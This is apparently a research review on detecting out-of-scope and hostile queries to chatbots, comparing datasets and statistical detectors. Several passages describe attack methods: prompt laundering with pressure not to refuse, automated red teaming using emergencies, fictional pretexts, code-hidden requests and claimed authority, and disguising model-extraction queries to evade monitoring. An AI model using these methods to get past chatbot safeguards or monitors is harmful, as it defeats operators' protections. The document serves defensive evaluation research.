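They also reused public collections of harmful requests and jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model ignore its safety rules. They paired each prompt with a random system prompt and assumed that the harmful prompts were off topic. This is usually true, but a request for dangerous medical advice may be paired with a health chatbot's system prompt, in which case it is on topic and still needs to be refused.

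The opposite mistake may be more common in JailbreakBench, one of these collections, because it also includes benign prompts. Chua and colleagues report precision on it, which requires some prompts that the detector should accept. If those are the benign prompts, many are probably mislabelled, since a harmless request paired at random with a specialised chatbot is usually off topic too. A detector would then lose precision for correctly refusing them.

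### Disguised questions and automated attackers

Lei and colleagues also disguised their borrowed questions, a step they call prompt laundering. They gave Llama-3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, each question and information about the target chatbot. The model placed the question inside an invented task from that chatbot's subject and ended by requesting the answer. Each question needed a separate disguise for each chatbot, so the 3,351 questions became 70,371 English queries, or 211,113 with Chinese and Hindi translations.

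A disguised query is useful for testing only if it still contains the original question. Lei and colleagues used a second model, Mistral-24B, to extract the core content of the original and rewritten queries and judge whether they matched. The average match was 98.55%. When both versions were multiple-choice questions, they also compared the answers, and 98.97% were the same. If the 98.55% figure holds for all 70,371 English queries, about 1,000 of them no longer contain the original question.

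Another result from Lei and colleagues suggests that the rewriting changes more than these checks indicate. Five language models answered the original MMLU questions and the versions rewritten for a banking chatbot. Accuracy fell by 12 to 14 percentage points on the rewritten versions, and each model gave the same answer to both versions only 73% to 77% of the time. Lei and colleagues attribute this to the disguise making the questions harder to answer, which is plausible, since a long scenario can distract a model, and a model that is guessing may change its answer anyway. But some of the changed answers could also come from rewritten questions that had lost a detail, which a model comparing "core content" might overlook. The true share of intact questions is therefore less certain than 98.55% suggests.

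Besides changing the subject, the rewritten queries are much longer than the originals, and the rewriting instructions called for added pressure on the chatbot not to refuse. Each query therefore combines a disguise with something close to an override. When a chatbot answers one, the test cannot show whether the disguise, the length or the pressure was responsible. A cleaner experiment would vary these one at a time.

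Lei and colleagues wrote each disguise in one attempt, but a persistent attacker learns from failure. Automated red teaming imitates this by using a language model as the attacker. The attacking model sends a message, the target chatbot replies, and an evaluating model scores how far the attack succeeded. The attacking model then uses the reply and score to write a better attempt.

Le, Goh and Tang (2026), also at Singapore's Government Technology Agency, used this method in *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*. GPT-4o served as both attacker and evaluator, and the targets were chatbots for the country's citizens. The researchers drew the types of attack from recent literature. These included inventing an emergency, using fiction or research as a pretext, hiding the request in computer code and claiming special authority. The final set has 159 attacks.

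The researchers built their own dataset because they consider the public ones too easy. They say older datasets repeat a few well-known attack templates and contrast them with greetings and simple factual questions. A detector can then score well by reacting to suspicious words, but it will later refuse legitimate users who use those words. Other datasets come from online games in which players try to make a model print a particular phrase, a goal most real attackers don't share.

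Le and colleagues hand-picked 770 benign queries from the real traffic of public-service chatbots. They deliberately included complicated but legitimate instructions that resemble attacks, such as commands about how to format or revise a piece of work. These queries test for false refusals much harder than benign greetings would. Because the queries are not a random sample, the false refusal rate measured on them does not estimate the rate in ordinary traffic.

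Le and colleagues' set labels queries only as "attack" or "benign", so a harmless off-topic question would count as benign, and the set does not measure how well a detector enforces scope. One model wrote all the attacks and people wrote all the benign queries, so a detector trained on similar data could again rely on writing style to tell them apart. The set has only 159 attacks, a limit Le and colleagues acknowledge. If a detector caught 90% of them, its true rate on attacks of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 84% to 94%. The set is also private, so outside researchers cannot check its labels.

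### Questions that a document cannot answer

Few of the queries described so far test the harder case from the first section, a sincere, on-topic question that the knowledge base does not cover. Researchers can produce such questions by having a language model read a document and write a related question that the document does not answer. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues cite one example, *ELOQ* by Peng, Nian and colleagues (2025), which provides resources to help language models better detect out-of-scope questions.

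Suppose a document gives the number of doses a vaccine requires, which is two, and the interval between them. The document can be used to answer a question about the interval but not one about the price of each dose. The two questions share most of their vocabulary, so a detector cannot separate them by subject and has to check whether the document contains the answer.

The label is reliable only if the chatbot receives just that document. A full knowledge base may give the price on another page, which would put the question in scope. Researchers therefore have to search the whole knowledge base to confirm that an answer is missing, and the result depends on the search method, as Hussain and Nielbo found with the Danish encyclopedia. They also have to check that the questions are realistic, because a generated question may ask for a detail that no real user would want.

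### Who decides that a query is out of scope?

In most of these sets, the out-of-scope labels came from a prompt or another model. An older method shows how such labels can be wrong even with safeguards. *OutFlip* (Choi, Shin and colleagues, 2021) generated out-of-scope training examples by replacing one word of an in-scope sentence. The program hid each word in turn to find the one an intent classifier relied on most. It then swapped that word for one with a different meaning, chosen so that the classifier's output would barely change. "What is my account balance?" might become "What is my account giraffe?", which the classifier would still treat as a question about a balance.

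The method fails if the classifier relies on the wrong word. Replacing "current" in "What is my current balance?" produces a question that is still about a balance but is labeled out-of-scope. To reduce such errors, Choi and colleagues replaced a word only if it was among the five that the classifier most often relied on for that intent.

They also discarded a new sentence if the classifier assigned it to a different intent, since the swap might have turned it into another legitimate request. This check cannot catch a sentence that has kept its original meaning, because the classifier's decision stays the same in that case too. Any set in which one model checks another's work can have the same weakness, if both models make the same errors about the boundary.

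Larson and colleagues' crowd workers also made such mistakes when asked for out-of-scope queries, and the researchers found them by checking. Language models may follow such instructions better than crowd workers do, but no one can tell from a dataset whose labels are taken straight from the instructions.

Wrong labels can make a worse detector outscore a better one. Suppose 1,000 queries in a test set are labelled out of scope, but the chatbot should answer 100 of them. A detector that makes every decision correctly refuses the other 900 and scores 90%. A cruder detector that refuses anything hostile-sounding may refuse all 1,000 and score 100%, although it has turned away 100 people with legitimate worries. Its false refusal rate does not include those refusals, because that rate covers only queries labelled in scope. Developers who train a detector on the same labels teach it to refuse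 such people.

The best person to assign a label is someone who knows what the chatbot's documents contain and what its operator wants it to answer. Two or three such people could read a set of 560 queries in a few days. Reading all 70,371 rewritten queries would be impractical, but a random sample of 400 would be enough to estimate an error rate near 10% to within about three percentage points.

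## How do statistical detectors recognise an out-of-scope query?

Statistical detectors score a query using its embedding or an intent classifier's output. Every method relies on an assumption about how in-scope queries differ from out-of-scope ones, and it makes errors where that assumption fails. Some detectors learn only from in-scope queries, while others also need out-of-scope examples.

### Confidence of the intent classifier

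The simplest method needs nothing beyond the intent classifier that the chatbot already has. The classifier gives each intent *i* a raw score *z*ᵢ, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The chatbot refuses the query if the largest probability is below a threshold. This assumes that the classifier spreads its probability over several intents when a query fits none of them. But the classifier may also do this when a query fits two. Qian and colleagues give the example of a customer who asks to talk to someone about a retirement account. If the chatbot has one intent for retirement accounts and another for reaching a human agent, the classifier may split the probability between them, and the chatbot may refuse a legitimate request.

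ODIN, a method from image recognition, can reduce this problem by dividing every raw score by a constant *T*, the temperature, before applying softmax. Suppose a chatbot has ten intents. The retirement query scores 6 on two of them and 0 on the other eight, so its largest probability is 0.50. An off-topic query scores 2.5 on one intent and 0 on the other nine, so its largest probability is 0.58. No threshold can accept the first query and refuse the second. At a temperature of 10, the largest probabilities are 0.16 for the retirement query and 0.12 for the off-topic one, so a threshold of 0.14 separates them.

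ODIN then shifts the input slightly in the direction that raises the largest probability and recomputes that probability, assuming that it rises more for in-scope inputs. For text, the shift has to apply to the embedding, because a word can't change by a tiny amount.

### Distance to known queries

The nearest-neighbour method stores the embeddings of known in-scope queries and measures the distance from a new query's embedding to the closest of them. If in-scope queries resemble one another, a new one should lie near a known one, so a large distance suggests that the query is out of scope. Many versions use the *k*-th closest embedding instead, so that the result doesn't depend on one odd example. A common measure is cosine distance, which is 0 for two embeddings that point the same way and 1 for two at right angles.

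IBM's Watson platform combines this distance with the classifier's confidence. According to Qian and colleagues, it applies the rule

final confidence = (1 − *f*(*d*)) × classifier confidence

where *d* is the cosine distance to the nearest stored example. If *d* is at least 0.5, *f*(*d*) is simply *d*. Below that, *f*(*d*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*d* − 0.5))), a curve that falls quickly towards zero, so close matches lose almost no confidence. The constant *a* sets how steep the curve is. Suppose the classifier's confidence is 0.6 and *a* is 10. At a distance of 0.1 the final confidence is 0.59, and the chatbot answers. At a distance of 0.7 it is 0.18, which is below the platform's default threshold of 0.2, so the chatbot refuses. If the nearest stored example is one that the designer labelled out of scope, the platform adds a constant to the distance.

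The centroid method is cheaper because it compares the query with a single point. Rzepka, Muraji and Obayashi (2026), in *Evaluating Lightweight Embedding Guardrails for Cost-Effective Misalignment Mitigation*, built such a detector for a Japanese chatbot on export controls. They averaged the embeddings **e**ᵢ of *N* = 86 in-scope questions into a centroid:

**C** = (1/*N*) Σᵢ **e**ᵢ

The detector refuses a query if the cosine similarity between the query's embedding and the centroid **C** is below a threshold. This assumes that the chatbot's subject forms one compact cluster, which is reasonable for export controls. If a city's chatbot covered both parking permits and school meals, its centroid would lie between the two topics and might be close to neither.

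Mahalanobis distance also measures from the mean, but it takes account of how widely the in-scope queries spread in each direction:

*d*(**q**) = √((**q** − **μ**)ᵀ **Σ**⁻¹ (**q** − **μ**))

Here **μ** is the mean embedding and **Σ** is the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers in the embeddings vary, separately and together. If in-scope queries have a standard deviation of 0.1 along one dimension and 0.3 along another, and the two are uncorrelated, a shift of 0.3 counts as three units along the first and one unit along the second. The method assumes that in-scope embeddings form a single elliptical cloud. A few hundred queries are also far too few to estimate **Σ** reliably, because it has 295,296 distinct entries when each embedding has 768 numbers.

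A detector from July 2026 avoids both difficulties. Xu, Kang and Lü (2026), in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding*, keep only the variance of each dimension and ignore how dimensions vary together. They also split the training queries of each intent into two clusters, since people can phrase the same request in quite different ways. Each cluster gets its own radius:

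*r* = *μ* + *λσ*

where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the distances from the cluster's training queries to its centre, and *λ* controls how generous the boundary is. The detector divides the query's distance from each centre by that cluster's radius and accepts the query if the smallest result is at most 1. Suppose a cluster has a mean distance of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and a query lies 11.5 from the centre. With *λ* = 0.5 the radius is 11, so the query falls outside the cluster. With *λ* = 1 the radius is 12 and the detector accepts it.

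### Subspaces and the PCA method

An embedding may contain 768 numbers, but queries on one subject may vary in only a few directions. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds these directions. The first principal component is the direction in which the embeddings vary most, and each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to all the earlier ones.

One way to use PCA is to measure how much of a query the main components fail to reproduce. If the columns of a matrix **P** are the leading components of the in-scope embeddings, and **q** is the query's embedding after subtracting their mean, the PCA residual is

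*r*(**q**) = ‖**q** − **PP**ᵀ**q**‖

In-scope queries are assumed to have small residuals and out-of-scope queries large ones. ViM (virtual-logit matching) combines this idea with the classifier's confidence by treating the scaled residual as the raw score of an extra intent. The out-of-scope score is exp(*αr*) / (exp(*αr*) + Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)), where *r* is the residual, *z*ⱼ is the raw score of real intent *j*, and the constant *α* brings the residual to the same scale as the real intents' scores. A query can therefore get a high out-of-scope score because its residual is large, because no real intent scores well, or both.

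Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues use PCA in nearly the opposite way. Their five-step method discards the residual and uses the query's position along the components it keeps.

1. A language model computes an embedding for every document in the knowledge base.
2. PCA finds the principal components of these embeddings, and the method keeps the first 200.
3. The developer chooses a smaller number *m* of these, either the *m* that explain the most variance or the *m* that best separate in-scope from out-of-scope training queries in a t-test.
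4. The method projects the training queries and the new query onto the chosen components, so that *m* numbers describe each query.
5. The training queries near the new one vote on its label. If there are none nearby, the new query counts as out of scope.

The t-test in step 3 compares the average positions of the two groups of queries along one component, relative to how much the positions vary:

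*t* = (mean of in-scope − mean of out-of-scope) / √(*s*²ᵢₙ/*n*ᵢₙ + *s*²ₒᵤₜ/*n*ₒᵤₜ)

where *s* is a group's standard deviation and *n* its number of queries. Suppose both groups have 100 queries and a standard deviation of 0.1. If their means along the first component are 0.20 and 0.19, *t* is only 0.7, so the component barely distinguishes them. If their means along the eighteenth component are 0.12 and 0.05, *t* is 4.9. The t-test therefore ranks the eighteenth component above the first, even though the documents vary less along it.

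In the COVID-19 data, the two components that ranked highest in the t-test were the 18th and the 3rd by variance. The best ball-shaped neighbourhood used 15 components, only four of which were among the first 15 by variance. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues also found that the preferred components often matched recognisable themes, such as vaccine eligibility and, in the substance-use data, how to conceal drug use.

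### A worked example in two dimensions

Projection multiplies the embedding by each component, number by number, and adds up the products to give one coordinate per component. Suppose a query P has the embedding (0.20, 0.25, 0.46), and the chosen components are (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0, 1). P's first coordinate is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.32 and its second is 0.46, so P lies at (0.32, 0.46).

Two more queries arrive, Q at (0.80, 0.20) and R at (0.10, 0.90). The table gives seven imaginary training queries and their distances from each new query.

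| Training query | Label | Position | Distance from P | Distance from Q | Distance from R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | In scope | (0.30, 0.40) | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| B | In scope | (0.40, 0.50) | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C | In scope | (0.20, 0.50) | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| D | Out of scope | (0.45, 0.35) | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| E | Out of scope | (0.80, 0.10) | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.06 |
| F | Out of scope | (0.90, 0.20) | 0.64 | 0.10 | 1.06 |
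| G | In scope | (0.70, 0.30) | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.85 |

In two dimensions the ball is a circle, here with a radius of 0.2. The chatbot answers P because three of its four neighbours (A, B, C and D) are in scope. It refuses Q because two of its three neighbours (E, F and G) are out of scope, and it refuses R because R has no neighbours.

The radius acts as the threshold. With a radius of 0.05, none of the three queries would have a neighbour, and the chatbot would refuse them all. With a radius of 0.45, C would be R's only neighbour, and the chatbot would answer R.

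A cube replaces the circle with a square centred on the query, adding the corners that the circle leaves out. A box may have a different length in each dimension, which lets the developer require a closer match along the components that matter most. With a box 0.4 wide and 0.1 high, only B and C would remain neighbours of P, because A and D differ from P by more than 0.05 in the second coordinate. The chatbot would still answer P, but based on only two votes.

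### Small supervised classifiers and neural collapse

A detector can learn one boundary from all the labelled queries instead of counting neighbours. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tried three standard classifiers on the projected queries. In the formulas below, **x** is the projected query.

- Logistic regression computes the probability that a query is in scope as 1 / (1 + exp(−(**w**·**x** + *b*))). Training sets the weights **w** and the constant *b*. The boundary is a flat surface.
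- A support vector machine, in its linear form, accepts a query if **w**·**x** + *b* is positive. Training places the boundary so that the gap between it and the nearest examples on either side is as wide as possible.
- A Gaussian mixture describes a group of queries as several overlapping bell-shaped clouds, with density Σₖ *π*ₖ*N*(**x**; **μ**ₖ, **Σ**ₖ), where *π*ₖ is the weight of cloud *k* and *N* is the normal density. A detector can fit one mixture to each group and choose the group with the higher density at **x**.

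All three assume that future out-of-scope queries will resemble those in the training data. They also have no rule for a query that lies far from every training example. A linear boundary divides the whole space in two, so a query unlike anything in training may still fall on the accepting side. In the worked example, R would get an answer if it lay on the same side of the line as A, B and C.

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues also adapted a more elaborate method from image recognition. It is named after neural collapse, the tendency of a well-trained classifier to give nearly identical embeddings to all examples of a class. Chatbot queries, unlike labelled images, do not come sorted into classes, so the researchers first grouped the in-scope queries into clusters, seven for COVID-19 and three for substance use. They then retrained the embedding model to pull each in-scope query towards its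 cluster's direction and push out-of-scope queries to right angles with every cluster direction. The score adds the classifier's largest probability to the query's average alignment with the cluster directions, and a high score means the query is in scope. They did not include this method in their main comparison on ordinary off-topic questions.

### Accuracy on ordinary off-topic questions

The table shows Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues' results on harmless questions from other subjects. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for components chosen by variance and the second for components chosen by the t-test. The test sets were evenly split, so a detector that refused everything would score 0.5.

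| Method | COVID-19 accuracy | Average over 16 domains | Average dimensions used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 0.942 / 0.985 | 0.909 / 0.901 | 7 / 13 |
| Cube | 0.937 / 0.951 | 0.902 / 0.900 | 6 / 15 |
| Box | 0.850 / 0.942 | 0.880 / 0.824 | 4 / 5 |
| Logistic regression | 0.981 / 0.966 | 0.951 / 0.951 | 140 / 125 |
| Support vector machine | 0.985 / 0.976 | 0.952 / 0.954 | 143 / 136 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.937 / 0.942 | 0.924 / 0.937 | 40 / 65 |
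| Mahalanobis distance | 0.990 | 0.930 | 768 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.976 | 0.952 | 768 |
| ViM | 0.937 | 0.851 | 768 |
| ODIN | 0.966 | 0.957 | 768 |

Most of these methods handle an obvious change of subject well. The differences between the best ones are too small to matter much, especially for COVID-19. The COVID-19 accuracies are all consistent with a test set of 206 queries, so the ball's 0.985 would mean three errors and the support vector machine's 0.976 would mean five. The averages over 16 domains are a better guide, and on these ODIN, the support vector machine, nearest neighbours and logistic regression are within about half a percentage point of one another.

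On average, the ball and cube methods make about nine or ten errors per hundred queries, roughly twice as many as the best methods, because they use so few dimensions. Choosing components by the t-test made the ball much better on COVID-19 but slightly worse on average, so the COVID-19 result does not carry over to other subjects. Mahalanobis distance did best on COVID-19 but scored only 0.800 on substance use. The substance-use collection covers legal and illegal drugs, mental health, treatment and recovery, so a single elliptical cloud may describe it poorly.

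Some of the scores may be too high. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues searched for the best radius and number of dimensions for each method and data set, but they mention only training and test queries. If they chose the settings that did best on the test queries, the detectors would do somewhat worse on new queries.

The COVID-19 queries may also have been unusually easy to recognise. When the researchers used embeddings from another model, ModernBERT, the cube method classified 193 of the 206 queries correctly, even though only 90 had any neighbour. With 103 queries of each kind, the detector must have accepted 90 legitimate queries and refused the other 13 along with every out-of-scope query, a false refusal rate of about 13%. The best cube had a side of just 0.02, so the detector seems to have accepted little except near-repeats of training queries. That would work in live use only if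 most users asked the same few questions.

Out-of-scope queries are harder to detect when they are on the chatbot's own subject. To test detectors on such queries, researchers often train them on some of a data set's intents and treat the rest as out of scope. Banking77, for example, has 77 intents, all about banking. When Xu and colleagues trained their detector on a quarter of these, it reached an F1 of 0.94 for out-of-scope queries. But about 75% of the test queries were out of scope, so a detector that labelled every query out of scope would score about 0.86. Two of the strongest earlier methods in the comparison scored about the same, at 0.85 and 0.87.

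Xu and colleagues' detector also combines a high detection rate with worse results on legitimate queries. With three quarters of the CLINC150 intents known, its out-of-scope F1 was the highest in the comparison at 0.87, but its average F1 on known intents was only 0.66, against 0.89 for the best earlier method. Its overall accuracy was also lower, at 80% against 87%. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the small language models that name the intent after a query has passed the detector. The strict boundary may also contribute. At the *λ* = 0.5 used for CLINC150, about 31% of a cluster's own training queries would lie outside the boundary if distances were normally distributed, although another cluster might accept some of them.

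The detector in *DROID* (Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues, October 2025) has higher published scores. It combines embeddings from two models, one general and one adapted to the chatbot's subject, and applies a threshold to the largest softmax probability. Its reported out-of-scope F1 on Banking77 is 0.97 with a quarter of the intents known and 0.91 with three quarters known. However, Rashwan and colleagues added 1,200 easier, off-topic queries from CLINC150 to every test set. These made up about 60% of the out-of-scope queries when three quarters of the Banking77 intents were known, so the results are not comparable with those of Xu and colleagues.

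The claimed gains over older methods are also uncertain. For several of these methods, almost all the figures in the two papers are identical to two decimal places, although the papers used different test sets. At least one team must have taken those figures from earlier work instead of testing the methods on its own queries. Rashwan and colleagues also report the same six scores for the simple confidence threshold on CLINC150 and on StackOverflow, a set of programming questions. This is probably a copying error.

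Queries from real customers are even harder. Across all their test sets, Qian and colleagues caught 79% of out-of-scope queries and handled 86% of in-scope ones correctly. On the three commercial chatbots in *HINT3*, the figures were 55% and 69%. These chatbots had few training examples, and their customers made spelling mistakes.

IBM ran the new detector on a random 10% of live traffic for months before users saw its effects. For more than 85% of queries, the chatbot's top confidence score changed by less than 10%. This reassured IBM that the detector would not disrupt its customers' chatbots, many of which use this score to decide when to hand over to a person. But nobody labelled the queries, so the trial did not measure how many out-of-scope queries the detector caught.

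### Setting the threshold and choosing what to reject

Suppose a developer measures the distance from ten labelled queries to their nearest stored neighbours. The five in-scope queries have distances of 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.30, and the five out-of-scope ones have 0.20, 0.35, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60. If the chatbot refuses every query with a distance above 0.18, it catches all the out-of-scope queries but also refuses the in-scope query at 0.30. Raising the threshold to 0.32 lets that query through, but also the out-of-scope one at 0.20. Both thresholds classify nine of the ten queries correctly, so the choice depends on which error is worse.

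Without out-of-scope queries to test on, a developer cannot compare how many of them each threshold would catch. The threshold is therefore usually set so that a fixed share of known in-scope queries pass. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues used 95% for the neural-collapse method. This keeps false refusals near 5% as long as new users write like earlier ones, but it does not guarantee any particular detection rate.

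Rashwan and colleagues give two conflicting accounts of how they set their threshold. In the first, they used only in-scope queries and picked the threshold with the highest accuracy. This cannot work, because raising the threshold on in-scope queries can only turn correct answers into refusals, so the best threshold would always be zero. In the second, the validation data also contained 221 unrelated questions, and the best threshold was 0.7. The second account must be the accurate one, so the detector did need examples of what to reject.

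Rzepka and colleagues chose the threshold with the highest accuracy on their 86 in-scope and 86 out-of-scope questions. Since they had computed the centroid from the same 86 in-scope questions, those questions probably lie closer to it than new ones would. They also had no in-scope questions left for testing, so they report how often the detector refused unwanted queries but not how often it refused legitimate ones. An operator would need to measure the latter before adopting the threshold.

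Out-of-scope examples also determine which components the t-test selects and where a supervised classifier draws its boundary. Developers who have no such examples can make them artificially. Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Scope Intent Detection with Self-Supervision and Discriminative Training*, used two kinds. The first comes from public collections on other subjects. The second is a blend of the embeddings of two queries with different intents:

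**h** = *θ***h**₁ + (1 − *θ*)**h**₂

where *θ* is a random number between 0 and 1. The blends lie between known intents and teach the classifier to keep its regions tight, while the borrowed questions cover the space further away. The blending assumes that nothing legitimate lies between two intents. But a point between "report a lost card" and "check my balance" may correspond to a customer asking for the balance on a lost card, which the bank's chatbot should answer.

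Rashwan and colleagues trained with both kinds of example and found that a few hundred of each were enough. Scores on CLINC150 and Banking77 were high even with very few examples, and detection clearly improved with more examples only on StackOverflow.

A detector trained on some kinds of out-of-scope query can miss others. Qian and colleagues compared their method with a classifier that treats "out of scope" as one more intent. The classifier caught 93% of out-of-scope queries on the chatbot's own subject, which came from the same unsupported topics as its training examples, but only 33% of queries on other subjects. Qian and colleagues' method caught 81% and 71% respectively, probably because it also takes into account how far a query is from everything the chatbot covers. A developer who trains a detector on one kind of unwanted query should therefore test it on another. The same concern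 applies to attacks, on which several of the detectors in this section did much worse.

### Time and cost

Once a query has an embedding, most of the detectors that Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues timed classify it in tens of microseconds. GPT-4o took 3.2 seconds to decide whether a query was in scope. At that speed, 10,000 queries would take nearly nine hours, compared with about half a second for a detector that takes 50 microseconds per query. Part of GPT-4o's time may come from the prompt, which in its best version contained long lists of example queries and asked for an explanation of each decision. A smaller model that replied with one word would be faster, but still far slower than a detector that only compares a few numbers.

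The microsecond timings exclude the time to compute the embedding. A RAG chatbot already embeds each query to search its documents, and the detector can reuse that embedding only if both use the same embedding model. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues used a smaller model for retrieval than for their detectors, so a chatbot built to their design would probably have to embed every query twice.

The embedding model therefore affects running time much more than the detector does. When Rzepka and colleagues ran their tests on a laptop, the embedding model that gave the best results took about ten times as long as a small one. Using 15 dimensions instead of 768 saves very little time by comparison. A better reason to use few dimensions is that developers can inspect them when investigating an error.

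However, a smaller model can work better than a larger one. Xu and colleagues replaced the language model that computed their detector's embeddings, which had 135 million parameters, with a sentence-embedding model of 22 million. With a quarter of the StackOverflow intents known, the out-of-scope F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.94. The smaller model was probably better because its developers had trained it to place sentences of similar meaning close together, as a distance-based detector requires.

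On a large platform, the detector also has to be quick to train. IBM's platform hosts over 100,000 customer-specific models, and designers retrain theirs repeatedly as they add intents, so Qian and colleagues wanted training to finish within a minute. In 99% of cases, training took less than 30 seconds and produced a detector of at most 70 megabytes. The platform allows ten milliseconds per query for intent classification, scope detection, entity recognition and spellchecking together, which is too little time to call a large language model for every message.

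Zaera and colleagues call a language model only when the intent classifier is uncertain. They run the classifier several times on the same query, each time with a random part of the network switched off, and measure how much its answers vary. If the answers agree, they keep the classifier's decision; otherwise, they use a fine-tuned language model to decide. This keeps average computation low, but the language model never receives out-of-scope queries that the classifier consistently misclassifies as a known intent.

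## Do detectors that pass simulated attacks also stop real ones?

Few operators publish the attacks their chatbots receive, so researchers can seldom test the same detectors on simulated and real attacks. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues had both attack queries generated by GPT-4o and messages from the 4chan raid on the vaccine chatbot VIRA. Most of their detectors scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on GPT-4o's attacks. On 201 hand-labelled 4chan messages, the scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.77, and only one of 16 detector variants scored higher than a rule that refuses every message.

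### How the two kinds of attack differ

The GPT-4o and 4chan messages should differ least in length and form, because the researchers steered GPT-4o towards the short statements typical of 4chan. They differ more in tone. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues call the 4chan messages noisy, whereas their published GPT-4o examples are complete, correctly spelled sentences without insults, even when the claim itself is offensive.

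The topics differ too. GPT-4o worked from VIRA's own questions and answers, so many of its attacks use the vocabulary of vaccine safety. The raiders had no such material, although roughly a quarter of the 201 labelled messages were probably on a subject that VIRA could answer (see the calculation below).

The t-test ranked different principal components highest for GPT-4o's attacks and the 4chan messages, which is some evidence of how these differences affect a detector. The researchers interpreted each component by reading the queries that scored highest on it. For GPT-4o's attacks, the top two components were the 15th by variance, which concerned quantities such as the number of doses, and the 97th, which concerned speculative worries about safety. For the 4chan messages, they were the 3rd, which concerned who may have the vaccine, and the 180th, which mixed general distrust with irrelevant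 questions. A detector tuned on GPT-4o's attacks may therefore rely on components that do little to identify 4chan's, although the two sets could still share lower-ranked components.

Language models also imitate ordinary users poorly, even when that is the explicit aim. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) studied whether people who copy a model's abilities through many accounts could disguise their queries as normal traffic. A language model rewrote school maths problems in the style of messages from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. A classifier still separated the rewrites from real prompts with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.98, and only 7.9% of the rewrites passed as user-like. When Khilar resampled the rewrites to match real prompts as closely as the classifier could measure, the resulting set was equivalent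 to only 151 distinct rewrites. Filtering simulated attacks for realism in this way might likewise leave few.

These rewrites were maths problems, not attacks, and the model that wrote them had only 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-4o writes much better, so its imitations may be harder to recognise. But the researchers who used it for VIRA asked it only to be brief and use more statements, not to imitate 4chan convincingly.

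If a detector can recognise machine writing, its score depends partly on who wrote each half of the test set. The table compares the VIRA study's three main tests.

| Test | Who wrote the in-scope queries | Who wrote the out-of-scope queries |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated attacks | VIRA's users | GPT-4o |
| 201 labelled messages | 4chan users | 4chan users |
| 300-query test | GPT-4o, rewording VIRA's queries | 4chan users |

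On the simulated attacks, a detector could score well by treating machine-like wording as a sign of an attack. This shortcut wouldn't help on the 201 messages, because both halves have the same source. On the 300 queries it would do harm, because the detector would refuse GPT-4o's rewordings and accept the raiders' queries. This may be one reason the detectors' scores fell, but nobody has measured how much they used the shortcut.

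### Scores on simulated and real attacks

For both tests in the next table, the detectors were trained on VIRA's COVID-19 queries as in-scope examples and GPT-4o's attacks as out-of-scope ones. Paired figures are again for components chosen by variance and by the t-test, in that order. The numbers of correct decisions and the last two rows were calculated from the published scores.

| Method | Simulated attacks, accuracy | 4chan, accuracy | 4chan, correct out of 201 |
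|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 0.937 / 0.937 | 0.682 / 0.761 | 137 / 153 |
| Cube | 0.937 / 0.922 | 0.766 / 0.682 | 154 / 137 |
| Box | 0.937 / 0.942 | 0.766 / 0.771 | 154 / 155 |
| Logistic regression | 0.903 / 0.864 | 0.582 / 0.572 | 117 / 115 |
| Support vector machine | 0.903 / 0.893 | 0.597 / 0.607 | 120 / 122 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.806 / 0.791 | 0.607 / 0.512 | 122 / 103 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.944 | 0.761 | 153 |
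| Nearest neighbours | 0.743 | 0.706 | 142 |
| ViM | 0.937 | 0.766 | 154 |
| ODIN | 0.849 | 0.353 | 71 |
| Refusing everything | 0.5 | 0.766 | 154 |
| Accepting everything | 0.5 | 0.234 | 47 |

About 154 of the 201 messages were out of scope and about 47 were in scope. The paper does not give these counts, but they can be inferred from its figures. In the first version, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues also reported what share of the messages had any training query nearby. The ball, cube and box methods refuse a query that has no neighbours, so a detector that found none for any message refused all 201. It scored 0.766, which means it was right to refuse about 154 of them.

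Refusing every message would therefore score 0.766 on this set. The best detector, the box with components chosen by the t-test, scored 0.771, which is one more correct decision out of 201. That difference could easily be chance.

The box may still have had a slight ability to tell the messages apart. In a separate test on 4chan messages, all of which the researchers counted as out of scope, it accepted about 8%. If it accepted the same share of the 201 messages, or about 15, then eight of those acceptances were right and seven wrong, whereas less than a quarter would have been right if it had accepted messages at random. But it would also have refused 39 of the 47 messages that VIRA could have answered.

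The three classifiers did worse. Logistic regression scored 0.582, about what a detector would score by refusing two thirds of the messages at random. ODIN had the best average on ordinary off-topic questions, but here it refused at most 71 of the 154 out-of-scope messages, and as few as 24 if it accepted every in-scope one. The researchers suggest that ODIN fails because noisy or hostile messages can still get a confident in-scope score, which ODIN then amplifies.

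### Why the best simulated scores were misleading

The ball with components chosen by the t-test shows how a detector can pass the simulated test without learning to recognise attacks. When the researchers trained it on ordinary questions from other subjects, its best radius was 0.22, and 99% of the test queries had a neighbour within that radius. When they trained it on GPT-4o's attacks, the best radius fell to 0.01, and only 44% of the test queries had a neighbour. GPT-4o's queries are probably so close to VIRA's that only a tiny ball can separate them.

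Here the detector refused all the attacks but also about 13% of the legitimate queries. This fits the pattern described in the previous section for ModernBERT embeddings, where a detector accepts little except near-repeats of its training queries.

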